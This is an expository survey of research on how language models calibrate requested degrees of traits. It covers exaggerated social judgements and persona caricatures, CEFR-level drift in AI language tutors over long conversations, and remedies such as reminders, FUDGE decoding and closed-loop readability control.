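Mühlenbernd (2026), in *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models draw conclusions as strongly as people do about a speaker who gives an exact or approximate number. For example, if Jamie's bicycle is stolen and an insurance agent asks what it cost, Jamie sounds more competent answering "$500" than "about $500". The difference matters less when a friend who is vaguely thinking of buying a bicycle asks.

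The human ratings came from an earlier experiment, in which 371 people each read one of six short dialogues and rated the speaker from 1 to 7 on traits such as competent, helpful and pedantic. Five of the ten significant effects were differences in how people rated exact and approximate speakers, and the other five were changes in that difference depending on whether the context called for precision. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which date from 2024 and 2025, then rated the same dialogues ten times each.

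The *effect size ratio* divides the model's effect, Δ_M, by the human one, Δ_H:

ESR = |Δ_M| / |Δ_H|

Suppose people rate the exact speaker half a point more competent than the approximate one, and a model makes the difference 1.2 points. The ratio is then 2.4. A ratio of 1 is a perfect match, and anything above 1 is an exaggeration. The *calibration deviation score* is the average distance from 1 over the ten effects:

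CDS = (1/10) × Σ |ESR − 1|

All three models got the direction of every effect right, but they differed widely in size. The table shows the calibration deviation score under four prompts, where lower is better:

| Model | Same instructions as people | Plus example about alternative wordings | Plus speaker's knowledge and motives | Both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
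| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.48 | 2.09 | 0.85 | 1.34 |

A model that gave every speaker the same rating would score 1, so with the ordinary instructions Gemini did worse than if it had ignored the wording. The score alone doesn't show the direction of the error, but Mühlenbernd reports that Claude and Gemini exaggerated the differences between exact and approximate speakers. If they exaggerated all five differences, their average ratios were about 1.8 and 2.4. Not all models exaggerated, even on this task, since GPT-4o-mini's differences were close to the human ones or smaller.

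Asking about the speaker's knowledge and motives helped the two models that exaggerated. Mühlenbernd attributes this to reasoning about the speaker, but the prompt also asked for a "balanced" evaluation, which is close to asking for a moderate rating. And it told the models to give only a number, so a model that doesn't reason before answering had nowhere to list the motives. The ratios can also make small differences look large. If people's ratings differ by only 0.1 and a model's differ by 0.3, the ratio is 3, although no one would notice the extra 0.2 points.

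These results concern judgement, and they don't imply that the same models exaggerate when they write. They could even imply the opposite. If Gemini treats a single "about" as a strong sign of incompetence, it might put only one such hint into a text, which would be too mild for human readers. That assumes a model writes by the same scale it judges by, which the experiment didn't test. The implication for measurement is clearer. A judge model that exaggerates small differences will make another model's gain look too high, whereas the essay judges described earlier compressed their scores.

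### Characters who keep mentioning who they are

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) had GPT-4 write online forum comments with the prompt "A [persona] posted the following comment on [topic]". They used 15 personas, such as "conservative", "woman" and "80-year-old", and topics ranging from broad ones like health to specific questions. GPT-4 wrote 100 texts for each combination.

Cheng and colleagues call a text a caricature if it meets two conditions. It must be possible to tell it apart from what the model writes for a plain "person", which they check with a trained classifier. It must also exaggerate what is typical of the persona. To measure this, they first collect the words that separate texts about the topic by a plain "person" from texts by the persona on no particular topic. These words define an axis from topic to persona, and the program computes the similarity of each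 text to that axis:

exaggeration = (s − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

Here s is the average similarity for the texts being tested, s_topic is the value for a plain "person" on the same topic, and s_persona is the value for the persona with no topic. A score of 0 means the text reads like anyone's comment on the topic, and a score of 1 means it reads as if the topic were missing from the prompt.

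Caricature scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas, and lowest for men and women. When asked for a nonbinary person's comment on computers and electronics, GPT-4 wrote about identity. Broad topics produced more caricature than specific ones. Scores fell when the researchers made the topic of health more specific in five steps. This may be because a prompt that says only "health" gives the model little to write about except the persona.

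The size of the excess is unknown, because the comparison is with GPT-4's default output and not with human text. Real conservatives write differently from the average person, so their posts wouldn't all score 0. A human writer given the same prompt would probably also make the persona show, since there is no other obvious reason for the prompt to mention it.

### Imitations of real users

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) compared model replies with human ones. They picked 1,186 people who had discussed the 2024 US election on X and had six models, a small and a large one each from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, reply to the same posts these people had replied to. One prompt gave only the user's political leaning as a number from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Another gave the user's biography and 30 past tweets.

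The number in the prompt is close to a graded instruction, and it mostly didn't lead to exaggeration. Many replies were politically neutral. When DeepSeek imitated right-leaning users, only about 45% of its replies leaned right, although the larger Gemini model was often partisan even with this prompt. When the prompt contained past tweets instead of the number, 95% of DeepSeek's replies for right-leaning users leaned right. For neutral users, the share of its replies that were neutral fell from 71% to 13%.

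The past tweets also led the models to overuse political symbols. Of the human replies, 12.5% contained an emoji and 3.7% a hashtag, whereas Mistral used them in over 49% of its replies. If that figure applies to each separately, Mistral used emojis about four times as often as people did and hashtags about thirteen times as often. The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's tweets as in human ones, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often. These are the most extreme cases from a long list, and the models used a few partisan hashtags slightly less often than people did.

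The comparison is stricter for toxicity, because Nudo and colleagues ranked each reply against 30 tweets by the user being imitated. Faithful imitations would be more toxic than the user's median tweet about half the time. Most models exceeded the median more often than that, and Google's models frequently wrote replies at least as toxic as the user's most toxic tweet.

A single reply may still look plausible. At the human rate, 30 tweets would include about one with a hashtag and four with an emoji. A model that generates each reply to be typical of the user may use hashtags constantly, even though the user does so only occasionally. This would matter a great deal when simulating a thousand users, but much less when writing one slightly partisan tweet.

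Nudo and colleagues also can't show whether mild leanings came out stronger than requested. They sorted users into left, neutral and right, so users at 0.3 and 1.0 ended up in the same group. Plotting the leaning of the replies against each user's original number would show the gain.

### Partisans who are further apart than real ones

Models also exaggerate when they estimate what other people think. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models, including GPT-4, to place the two main US parties on ten political issues. They compared the answers with where Democrats and Republicans placed themselves in a national survey, and with where people placed the parties. Their measure of exaggeration, γ, comes from this equation:

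predicted R = (1 + γ) × actual R − γ × actual D

R and D are the average positions of Republicans and Democrats. If the real averages were 5 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, a γ of 0.5 would put Republicans at 6. The survey respondents had an average γ of 0.44. The models ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, with GPT-4 at 0.89. The values varied so much between issues that the smaller differences may be due to chance.

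Part of the excess may come from the question, which asked about parties, because a party's platform can be more extreme than its average voter. But people answered the same question, so the gap between their answers and the models' answers is stronger evidence of exaggeration than the gap between the models' answers and voters' own views.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) used chatbots to represent Democrats and Republicans on environmental issues and found that both chatbots expressed more extreme views than the people they represented. Even so, the Republican chatbot was far closer to real Republicans than Democrats' beliefs about them were. Human ratings of realism are therefore a poor test for caricature, since a reader who finds a model's version of a mild conservative believable may have the same exaggerated view of conservatives.

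### A demand to show the trait, or too few ways to show it

One explanation is that a model treats any trait in the prompt as something it must display. Shin, Lee and Lim (2026) found this with personal facts in *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*. They gave four models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1, a line of conversation and facts about a character that were unrelated to it. The average score for overusing facts rose from 0.60 with no facts in the prompt to 0.82 with one and 0.90 with a short list. The 0.60 is odd because the models had no facts to overuse, so only the increase is informative.

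Shin and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for satisfying every condition in a prompt, which leads them to treat a description as a set of instructions. To reduce this habit, they computed the average difference in a model's internal activations between prompts with all the facts and prompts with only the relevant ones, then subtracted it. For Llama 3.1, this lowered overuse from 0.92 to 0.74. A correction computed on one set of characters also worked on a differently written set, though less well, which suggests that the habit doesn't depend on particular traits.

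But a fact such as "I like gardening" has no degree. When prompts did give a degree, it had some effect on the models' outputs. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), models played jurors with a political score from −5 (conservative) to +5 (liberal). Strong conservatives always gave the harshest verdicts, strong liberals usually gave the mildest, and weaker leanings generally had smaller effects. If the models had treated any mention of a leaning as a full demand, a score of −1 would have had the same effect as −5. These results are for verdicts, though, and the jurors' written arguments could be less finely graded.

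The other explanation is that the model knows only a few strong markers of a trait. It might want to write a mildly progressive tweet but have nothing between a neutral sentence and a rainbow emoji. Jeoung and colleagues describe a related bias in people, who give too much weight to whatever best distinguishes a group. They measure how distinctive an attribute a is by comparing how common it is in the group and outside it:

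distinctiveness = P(a | group) / P(a | comparison group)

Red hair, for example, comes to mind as typically Irish because about 10% of people of Irish descent have it, compared with under 2% of the world's population, even though most Irish people don't. Similarly, a rainbow emoji can be a strong sign of a progressive writer even though most progressives rarely use one.

*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) offers some support for this view. The researchers built simulated partisans from survey answers and then removed political statements from the prompts. With full descriptions, the simulated parties were more hostile to each other than real partisans are. When the researchers removed more statements, the hostility fell below the human level, and no version matched all three of the study's human benchmarks. The models evidently relied on a few explicit cues. However, a model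 that treats every cue as a demand would also produce less hostility once the cues were removed.

Some models can portray the parties more moderately than they do by default, at least in numbers. When Jeoung and colleagues' prompt warned about stereotyping, GPT-4's score on an index of exaggerated distinctiveness dropped from 115 to 27, compared with 18 for the survey answers. The warning didn't lower every model's score; Llama 3 8B's rose from 11 to 17.

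### How to tell the explanations apart

Comparing "slightly sarcastic" with "sarcastic" would show whether models exaggerate mild requests, but not why. Both explanations predict that the two requests will produce similar texts. These changes to the prompt would be more revealing:

| Change to the prompt | If the model treats a mention as a demand | If it knows only strong markers |
|---|---|---|
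| "Show this only where it fits" | Sarcasm becomes rarer and milder | Sarcasm becomes rarer but stays just as strong |
| Ban the most overused markers | The model finds other ways to be sarcastic | Most of the sarcasm disappears |
| Add mildly sarcastic texts by people | The output is still more sarcastic than the examples | The output moves close to the examples |

The imitations of X users come closest to the last of these. The models had 30 real tweets to copy from and still tended to be ruder than the user, which supports the demand explanation. But the prompt also described the tweets as showing the user's personality and tone, which encouraged the models to display that personality.

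A full test would need people to write from the same prompts as the models, because anyone asked for a slightly sarcastic reply will include some sarcasm. It would also need prompts with no degree word, which Tabach left out. Kim and Khalid found emotional replies that were too weak, while a small Llama model sometimes made a text far more formal than requested. The test should therefore cover several attributes, since one model might exaggerate sarcasm and still understate joy.

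The status updates from Serapio-García and colleagues' personality test may already provide some evidence on whether models exaggerate mild requests. The average score at each requested level would show whether prompts for "a bit talkative" produced updates that were too talkative.

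## Language-learning levels that converge over a long conversation

Most of the tests described so far scored single replies or short exchanges. A language tutor has the harder job of holding one level for a whole lesson. In *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025) had four small open models tutor beginner, intermediate and advanced learners of Spanish. The models wrote the simplest Spanish for beginners and the hardest for advanced learners, but the differences shrank over nine turns. The charts are fairly convincing evidence of this drift, but they don't show its cause. Experiments with real learners and with newer models partly help to explain it.

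### The European levels

The Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which dates from 2001, has six levels: A1 for beginners, then A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2. It describes each level by what a learner can do. At A1, learners can introduce themselves and answer questions about where they live if the other person talks slowly. At B1, they can deal with most situations while travelling. At C1, they can understand long, demanding texts and recognise implicit meaning.

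A request for "A1 Spanish" gives a model much more information than "formality 2 out of 7" does, but it doesn't define an A1 text precisely enough to calculate a calibration error. The level descriptions are the same for every language, and the short official summary doesn't specify which words or grammar belong to a level.

### 360 simulated lessons

The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all from 2024 or early 2025. In each lesson the same model played tutor and student, with a separate chat history for each role. The tutor's system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) included the level (A1, B1 or C1) and its official summary. It also included instructions to limit grammar and vocabulary to that level, ask questions, and correct mistakes and explain them in detail.

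The researchers told the student model only that it was learning Spanish and talking to a teacher, without specifying a level. Each lesson began with the student saying "Hola" and lasted nine turns. They ran 30 lessons for each combination of level and model, 360 in total, and scored only the tutor's messages.

Their main measures were three readability formulas for Spanish. The best known, Fernández Huerta, is an adaptation of an English formula:

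score = 206.84 − 60 × (syllables / words) − 1.02 × (words / sentences)

A higher score means an easier text. The score drops 15 points if words average a quarter of a syllable longer or sentences average about 15 words longer. The second formula is nearly the same, and the third counts letters instead of syllables.

The researchers also measured message length, surprisal (how improbable the text is according to a separate language model), and the average distance between a word and the word it depends on grammatically. In "the old dog barked", for example, "the" depends on "dog", two words away. The average distance tends to be greater in complicated sentences.

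### The right order, on average

For each model and measure, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan fitted this equation to the tutor's messages:

y = β₀ + β₁ · B1 + β₂ · C1 + u + ε

Here y is a message's score. B1 and C1 equal 1 for messages from lessons at that level and 0 otherwise, so β₀ is the average at A1 and the other two coefficients are the differences between the B1 and C1 averages and that average. The term u is an offset for each lesson, which allows some lessons to be harder than others throughout, and ε is the remaining variation.

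The table shows the resulting averages on the Fernández Huerta scale. The last two columns give the estimated chance that a random lesson at one level has a harder average than a random lesson at the level below it. These estimates are based on the published standard errors and assume normally distributed scores.

| Model | A1 | B1 | C1 | B1 harder than A1 | C1 harder than B1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
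| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8 | 88.2 | 80.2 | 88% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.3 | 93.0 | 80.5 | 77% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.1 | 86.6 | 79.2 | 87% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100.5 | 91.8 | 88.2 | 92% | 72% |

All four models put the levels in the right order. B1 is 4 to 9 points below A1, and C1 is 12 to 17 points below A1. But Gemma's intermediate Spanish (B1) is close to its beginner Spanish (A1), whereas Qwen's is close to its advanced Spanish (C1), so a teacher who switched between these two models would get a different B1 from the same prompt.

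The advanced tutors may also have written too simply. On one common reading of the scale, their average scores of 79 to 88 indicate text suited to children aged about 10 to 12. This is weak evidence, though, because the formulas were designed for longer texts and people tend to use short sentences in conversation. A human tutor chatting with an advanced learner might score similarly.

Message length followed the same order, averaging 93 to 163 tokens (word pieces) at A1 and 238 to 266 at C1. Grammatical distance separated the levels less clearly, especially for Gemma and Mistral. Surprisal fell from A1 to C1 in three models, perhaps because short sentences give the scoring model less context, but Qwen's differences were not statistically significant.

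### Gaps that shrink turn by turn

Over the nine turns, the tutors' messages became longer and harder to read at every level. The A1 messages changed enough to narrow the gaps between levels. The pattern recurred across models and measures, with exceptions such as a jump in Gemma's B1 readability scores near the end. This is a problem for beginners, because the lesson gets harder as it goes on.

The evidence for the narrowing comes only from charts. The equation above has no term for the turn, so its coefficients are averages over the whole lesson. If the gap between A1 and C1 started at 24 points and fell steadily to 6, the equation would give a gap of 15, just as it would for a constant gap of 15. Adding the turn and its interaction with the level would test for narrowing directly, and anyone could do this because the dataset is public.

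Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the drift leads to "largely overlapping distributions". But their charts pool all nine turns, so some of the overlap may have been there from the start. The percentages in the table are higher than that overlap would suggest because they compare averages over whole lessons. A learner, though, has to understand each message as it arrives.

The researchers describe the drift as a return to unconstrained behaviour. They didn't test a tutor without a level in its prompt, so the charts can't show what the models were returning to. If it were a fixed style somewhere between A1 and C1, the C1 messages should have become easier, but they became harder. Part of the general rise in difficulty may come from lessons opening with greetings, which are easy at any level, before moving on to real topics. The instruction to explain mistakes in detail could also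 have made the beginner lessons harder, since grammar is difficult to explain in A1 Spanish.

### A fading prompt or a tutor that adapts

The narrowing has two main explanations. The system prompt may lose influence as the chat history grows, because it makes up a shrinking share of what the model reads. Alternatively, the tutor may adapt to the student. All three kinds of tutor talked to much the same student, who had no assigned level and presumably wrote ordinary fluent Spanish. An A1 tutor and a C1 tutor that both adapt to that student will end up writing alike.

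The design can't separate the effect of a longer history from the effect of the student's messages, because each turn adds to both. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan acknowledge that the student may have caused the drift. They don't expect human students to change the result much, since other work has found that models also drift from system prompts when the messages come from real users.

There is good evidence that models adapt. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, found that two models make more similar grammatical choices as their conversation goes on. In *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), models continued everyday dialogues. The chat version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.73 for the novelty of its words, compared with 0.76 for people, which means it reused earlier words slightly more than people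 did. The experiment by Fazzi and colleagues, in which the moods of happy and unhappy characters nearly merged after 20 rounds, may be another example.

The most useful evidence that adaptation isn't the whole explanation comes from real learners. In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) had six students of Japanese talk to tutors based on Qwen2.5 72B, a larger model from 2024. Most of the students were beginners, so a tutor that matched them should have kept its Japanese simple, but the tutors that relied on prompts alone used gradually harder Japanese over six turns.

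That result is suggestive, but each point on the chart is based on only about six replies. The software that transcribed the students' speech may also have corrected their mistakes, so the tutor could have received better Japanese than they spoke.

An experimenter could separate the explanations by giving the student a level as well. If A1 tutors drift just as much with A1 students as with C1 students, adaptation can't be the main cause. Writing the student's messages in advance would stop the student from changing in response to the tutor. Another version could put a long neutral text between the system prompt and the first message, to lengthen the history without adding anything from the student.

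Jin and colleagues came close to testing this in a simulation that paired each of five student levels with each of five tutor levels. Their main results pool all 25 pairings, and three conversations per pairing would be too few for a firm answer.

### What happens to attention

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, looked for a cause inside the model. Two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French", talked for eight rounds. At each round the researchers replaced the partner's latest message with a test question, and a program scored how well the answer followed the prompt, from 0 to 1. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow its partner's.

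The drift also appeared when the partner had no system prompt, so it doesn't require a competing instruction. But that partner still chatted in the model's default style, as the student in the Spanish lessons did, and the chatbot could have been adapting to that style.

When a model chooses its next word, it gives each earlier piece of text a weight, called *attention*. Li and colleagues added up the weights on the system prompt:

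π(t) = Σ α(t, i)

The sum runs over the tokens i of the system prompt, α(t, i) is the weight on token i at step t, and all the weights on the conversation so far add up to 1. If the model spread its attention evenly, a prompt of 300 tokens would get 30% of it after 1,000 tokens and 10% after 3,000. In Llama 2 7B, the prompt's share instead stayed nearly constant within each reply and dropped sharply between turns. Li and colleagues note that this shows only that attention to the prompt and compliance with it fall together. Their prompts were also mostly instructions that a model either follows or breaks, so they are a poor guide to how a model's adherence to a requested degree changes.

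### Other drifting degrees

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly models showed a character's traits over much longer conversations. They assigned fictional characters to seven models from 2025, including Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran more than 100 rounds with user messages fixed in advance. At ten points they interviewed the model about its personality. Its trait scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no assigned character.

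Here the user couldn't adapt to the model, and the conversations fitted well within the amount of text each model can read. The drift can therefore occur without an adapting partner and while the prompt is still in view. It also depends on the kind of conversation, not just the length. Scores moved closer to the model's default in conversations about practical tasks, such as planning a trip, than in equally long interviews about the character. A request for recipes probably elicits a model's usual manner more strongly than a question about the character's favourite book.

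*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on current models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played students with moderate or severe ADHD symptoms who told a friend about their school day. After every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 54, and the symptoms faded over 28 turns.

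The researchers left out students with mild symptoms because earlier work had found negligible drift for them. That finding fits the idea that models drift back towards their default, since a character already close to the default would change little. The same idea would also explain why beginner Spanish is hard to maintain, if these models normally write at a near-native level.

The test's main results combine moderate and severe symptoms, so they don't show whether the two converge. The test also measures drift from the model's own first few replies, so a character that was much too mild throughout would count as perfectly stable.

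### Whether the drift levels off

Nine turns are too few to tell whether the Spanish levels would merge completely or settle at a smaller gap. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift generally settles. They measured the divergence D between the word probabilities of a small model and those of GPT-4.1 at each turn, and fitted a line to the changes:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b · D(t)

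If b is negative, divergence tends to shrink when it is above the equilibrium D* = −a / b and grow when it is below it. For Llama 3.1 8B, D* was 20.4.

A negative b is weak evidence of convergence because random noise can also produce one. An unusually high value is likely to be followed by a lower one, even in a series that rises steadily. Stronger evidence is that the divergence stayed within a narrow band from early to late turns. But the reading level could still change while its distance from GPT-4.1 stays stable, and the conversations lasted only about ten turns.

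### Repeating the instruction

The simplest remedy is to remind the model what it should be doing. Leins and colleagues inserted messages that applied only to the model's next reply and compared the rate of drift with that of conversations without any:

| Inserted message | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|
| The full system prompt again | 35–38% |
| A fixed two-sentence reminder | 22–27% |
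| New instructions about the symptoms that had changed | 87% |

If a character's score would otherwise fall by 10 points, it would fall by about 6.3 points with the prompt repeated and 1.3 with the specific instructions. Inserting the message only when the judges detected drift worked no better than inserting it on a fixed schedule. The fixed schedule affected only three of the 14 replies, so repeating the prompt before every reply might do more.

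The 87% figure is probably somewhat inflated. A separate model wrote the specific instructions from a table of the judges' ratings, and the same judges then measured the result, so the instructions could have targeted whatever these judges notice. Even so, the idea would transfer easily to language tutoring. For example, a program could tell the tutor that its last few sentences averaged 20 words and that it should return to about eight.

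In the experiment by Dongre and colleagues, reminders of the user's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered Llama's estimated equilibrium about 14%, from 20.4 to 17.6. A judge model's ratings of three models rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points out of 5. In some cases the drift resumed after the reminder.

Li and colleagues compared repeating the system prompt with two methods that change the model's calculations. One multiplies the prompt's effect on each word choice, as *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* does for its sliders. This method worked very well in the first round but poorly in long conversations, so a slider that sets the right formality for one email may not maintain it through a long chat.

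The other change, *split-softmax*, raises the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. This method did better early in the conversation, and repetition did better later. All three methods lowered the model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge, and stronger settings lowered it more.

### Controlling each word

A tutor can also keep to a level without relying on the prompt. Jin and colleagues used a method called FUDGE, in which a small classifier reads the unfinished sentence and predicts whether the finished one will be at the target level. In its basic form, the method multiplies two probabilities:

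P(next word | text so far, level) ∝ P(level | text so far + next word) × P(next word | text so far)

Suppose the model would choose between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the classifier's estimated probability of a beginner-level sentence is 20% after the first word and 90% after the second. Multiplying each word's two probabilities gives 0.12 and 0.36, which rescale to 25% and 75%, so the second word is now more likely. Jin and colleagues used a weighted version of this calculation. Because the target level affects the choice of every word, its influence can't fade as the conversation gets longer.

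In the test with six learners, each student read the tutor's replies, marked the words they didn't know and said whether they had understood the reply as a whole:

| Method | Replies understood | Unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 39.4% | 17.2% |
| Detailed prompt | 58.3% | 11.0% |
| Best of five replies | 58.3% | 12.1% |
| FUDGE | 83.3% | 8.0% |

The detailed prompt described the level and included a sample dialogue and 100 expressions the student knew. It helped, but the tutor still drifted from that level. With FUDGE, the share of unknown words stayed low for all six turns, and the students rated the replies it produced as more natural than those from either prompt.

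The study is small, with 36 replies per method, though a few may be missing for the short prompt, since its figure fits 13 of 33 replies. FUDGE's 25-point advantage over the detailed prompt has a margin of error of about 20 points, and more after accounting for each student rating several replies. The improvement was also smaller in the simulation, where unknown words fell from 15.7% with the short prompt to 13.3% with FUDGE. It was smaller partly because those averages include tutors at the highest level, where by definition no word is too hard.

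FUDGE needs access to the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services don't fully provide. It also needs a classifier for each language.

### Training the tutor

Further training could make a model use a level by default, but there is little evidence so far that it prevents drift. *Controlling Language Difficulty in Dialogues with Linguistic Features* (2025) tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that were trained on textbook dialogues labelled by level. These models controlled difficulty about as well as prompting with examples did. They also produced better dialogues, particularly at C2, where the quality of the prompted dialogues fell sharply. The comparison covers the overall level, not how it changes from turn to turn.

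Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TACT*, trained Qwen3.5 4B to choose suitable teaching moves in English lessons, such as giving a hint instead of the answer. Its score on 78 tutoring situations rose from 0.629 to 0.832, slightly above the best commercial model they tested. After short conversations, 50 learners rated the trained tutor 5.54 out of 7 on average and the original 5.15. But each of the 78 situations tests a single reply, and the learners rated qualities such as guidance and encouragement, so a tutor could improve on all of these measures and still drift from A1 to B1 during a lesson.

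Training on whole conversations seems more promising. Leins and colleagues cite Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), who rewarded models for staying consistent with an assigned character over many turns and reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. A language tutor could be given a similar reward for keeping every message in a lesson at the requested level, if the measure of difficulty is good enough to train on.

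## Reading levels enforced by measuring and regenerating

A program can score the reading level of each draft and have the model revise it until the score matches the requested level. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) tested this on English reading passages with four commercial models from 2025. A plain prompt produced the requested reading difficulty in 21% to 32% of cases, and the program did so in 93% to 99%. The improvement is large, but the two tests differed in more than the feedback, and no human readers checked the results.

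### Five levels and a length correction

The program scores a text with four formulas: Flesch-Kincaid, the Automated Readability Index, Coleman-Liau and Gunning Fog. Each one estimates the US school grade needed to read the text, based on the length of its sentences and words. The average of the four is the text's grade, g, and each of the five difficulty levels is a band of grades:

| Level | Band | Length factor |
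|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–8 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 8–10 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 10–12 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 12–14 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 14–20 | 1.00 |

The last column corrects a problem from the pilot runs, where texts came out too short, and more so at the easier levels. The program therefore asks for more words than the user wants:

words requested = max(80, length factor × words wanted)

For a 300-word passage at Level 1, the program asks the model for 420 words. It still checks the draft against the original 300, accepting 270 to 360 words. If a draft falls outside that range, the model writes another, and the program keeps the one closest to 300. The paper doesn't report the lengths of the pilot texts, but a factor of 1.40 suggests that Level 1 texts had only about 70% of the requested words.

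With the correction, the models still needed about two attempts per passage on average, and the final lengths were off by 7% to 12%.

### One run with numbers

If a passage is outside its band, the program calculates how far it is from the centre c, in units of half the band's width h:

D = |g − c| / h

The sign of g − c shows whether the text is too hard or too easy. The program then asks the model to replace words, restructure sentences or do both. The model edits the passage and doesn't write a new one. An edit must either land in the band or reduce D, and it must also keep enough of the content:

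fidelity = 0.45 × names kept + 0.35 × numbers kept + 0.20 × keywords kept

Each term is a share from 0 to 1. The program discards edits with a fidelity below 0.72, or below 0.85 for some small edits. It stops when the text is in the band or after five rounds.

The paper contains no example run, so this one is invented. The program has a passage about marine life, and the target is Level 2, where the centre is 9 and h is 1.

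| Step | Words per sentence | Grade | Grade minus centre | Fidelity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 | 12.5 | +3.5 | – | Too hard |
| Shorter sentences | 17 | 10.8 | +1.8 | 0.98 | Keep and continue |
| Simpler words | 17 | 9.6 | +0.6 | 0.58 | Discard |
| Both | 16 | 9.5 | +0.5 | 0.96 | Keep and stop |

The second edit brought the text into the target reading-level band but dropped half of the names and numbers, so the program returned to the version that scored 10.8 and tried a different kind of edit.

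Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues point out a gap in their fidelity check. An edit that changes "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" would pass because it keeps the number.

### How often the texts hit the band

In the first test, each model wrote 38 passages from a plain prompt with the length correction. In the second, the program adjusted 80 existing passages per model.

| Model | Plain prompt | With the loop | Average edit rounds |
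|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 31.6% | 92.5% | 1.78 |
| grok-4.1-fast | 21.1% | 98.8% | 1.74 |
| gemini-3-flash | 31.6% | – | – |
| deepseek-v3.2 | – | 95.0% | 1.68 |

The paper doesn't report hit rates for each level, but it gives the average distance from the centre of each band. Adding that distance to the centre gives these average grades. The ranges cover the different models, and some are too wide because the paper combines neighbouring levels.

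| Level | Band | Plain prompt | With the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–8 | 3.8–5.3 | 7.7–8.0 |
| 2 | 8–10 | 5.8–7.3 | 8.8–9.2 |
| 3 | 10–12 | 16.5–17.7 | 10.8–11.2 |
| 4 | 12–14 | 21.6–24.6 | 12.8–13.2 |
| 5 | 14–20 | 25.6–28.6 | 18.6–19.1 |

With a plain prompt, the easy texts were too easy and the rest were far too hard. The reading grade rose by at least 20 points between Levels 1 and 5 instead of the intended 10, a gain of at least 2. Half of that rise came between Levels 2 and 3. In contrast, Qwen3 8B changed its output by only a third of the amount requested in its numeric prompts.

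The models may have used a different scale. The paper doesn't print its prompts, so it's unclear whether they included the grade bands. A model told only that 5 is the hardest of five levels could reasonably write like an academic journal. The researchers conclude that the solution is feedback, "not a better prompt", but they didn't test a better prompt. The errors were so regular that they could have corrected the difficulty in advance, as they did the length.

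The comparison favours the loop in two other ways. The loop started from existing passages, and the paper doesn't say how many of them were already in the target band. It also had up to five chances to improve each text. If every plain attempt had an independent 32% chance of success, at least one of six attempts would hit the band about 90% of the time. Repeating the prompt without feedback would probably do worse, since the errors at Levels 3 to 5 were large and always in the same direction. But a test of best-of-N sampling would have shown how much the feedback itself contributes.

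The loop was least precise at Levels 1 and 5, where the texts stayed on the hard side of the band. The researchers suggest that small edits leave little room to move at the ends of the scale. The stopping rule may also contribute, because the loop stops revising a text that starts too hard as soon as its difficulty drops below the band's upper edge.

The loop is also expensive for a short passage. The average cost ranged from 8,754 tokens for deepseek-v3.2 to 19,605 for gpt-5-mini.

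### What a more detailed prompt can do

There is good evidence that a better prompt helps. Malik, Mayhew and colleagues (2024), in *From Tarzan to Tolkien*, asked GPT-4 and two small open models to write short stories from 50 plots, each at a random CEFR level from A1 to C2. A trained scorer placed the stories on a scale from 1 to 6. The error is the squared distance from the requested level, averaged over the stories:

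| Prompt | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No level | 3.66 | 3.89 | 3.23 |
| Level named | 0.57 | 1.68 | 2.76 |
| Requested level described | 0.39 | 1.20 | 1.84 |
| All levels described | 0.34 | 1.31 | 1.67 |
| All levels described, plus an example of the requested one | 0.28 | 1.19 | 1.53 |

GPT-4's typical error fell from about 0.75 of a level to 0.53. The most detailed prompt used about seven times as many tokens as the one that only named the level. Adding examples of all six levels didn't reduce the error further.

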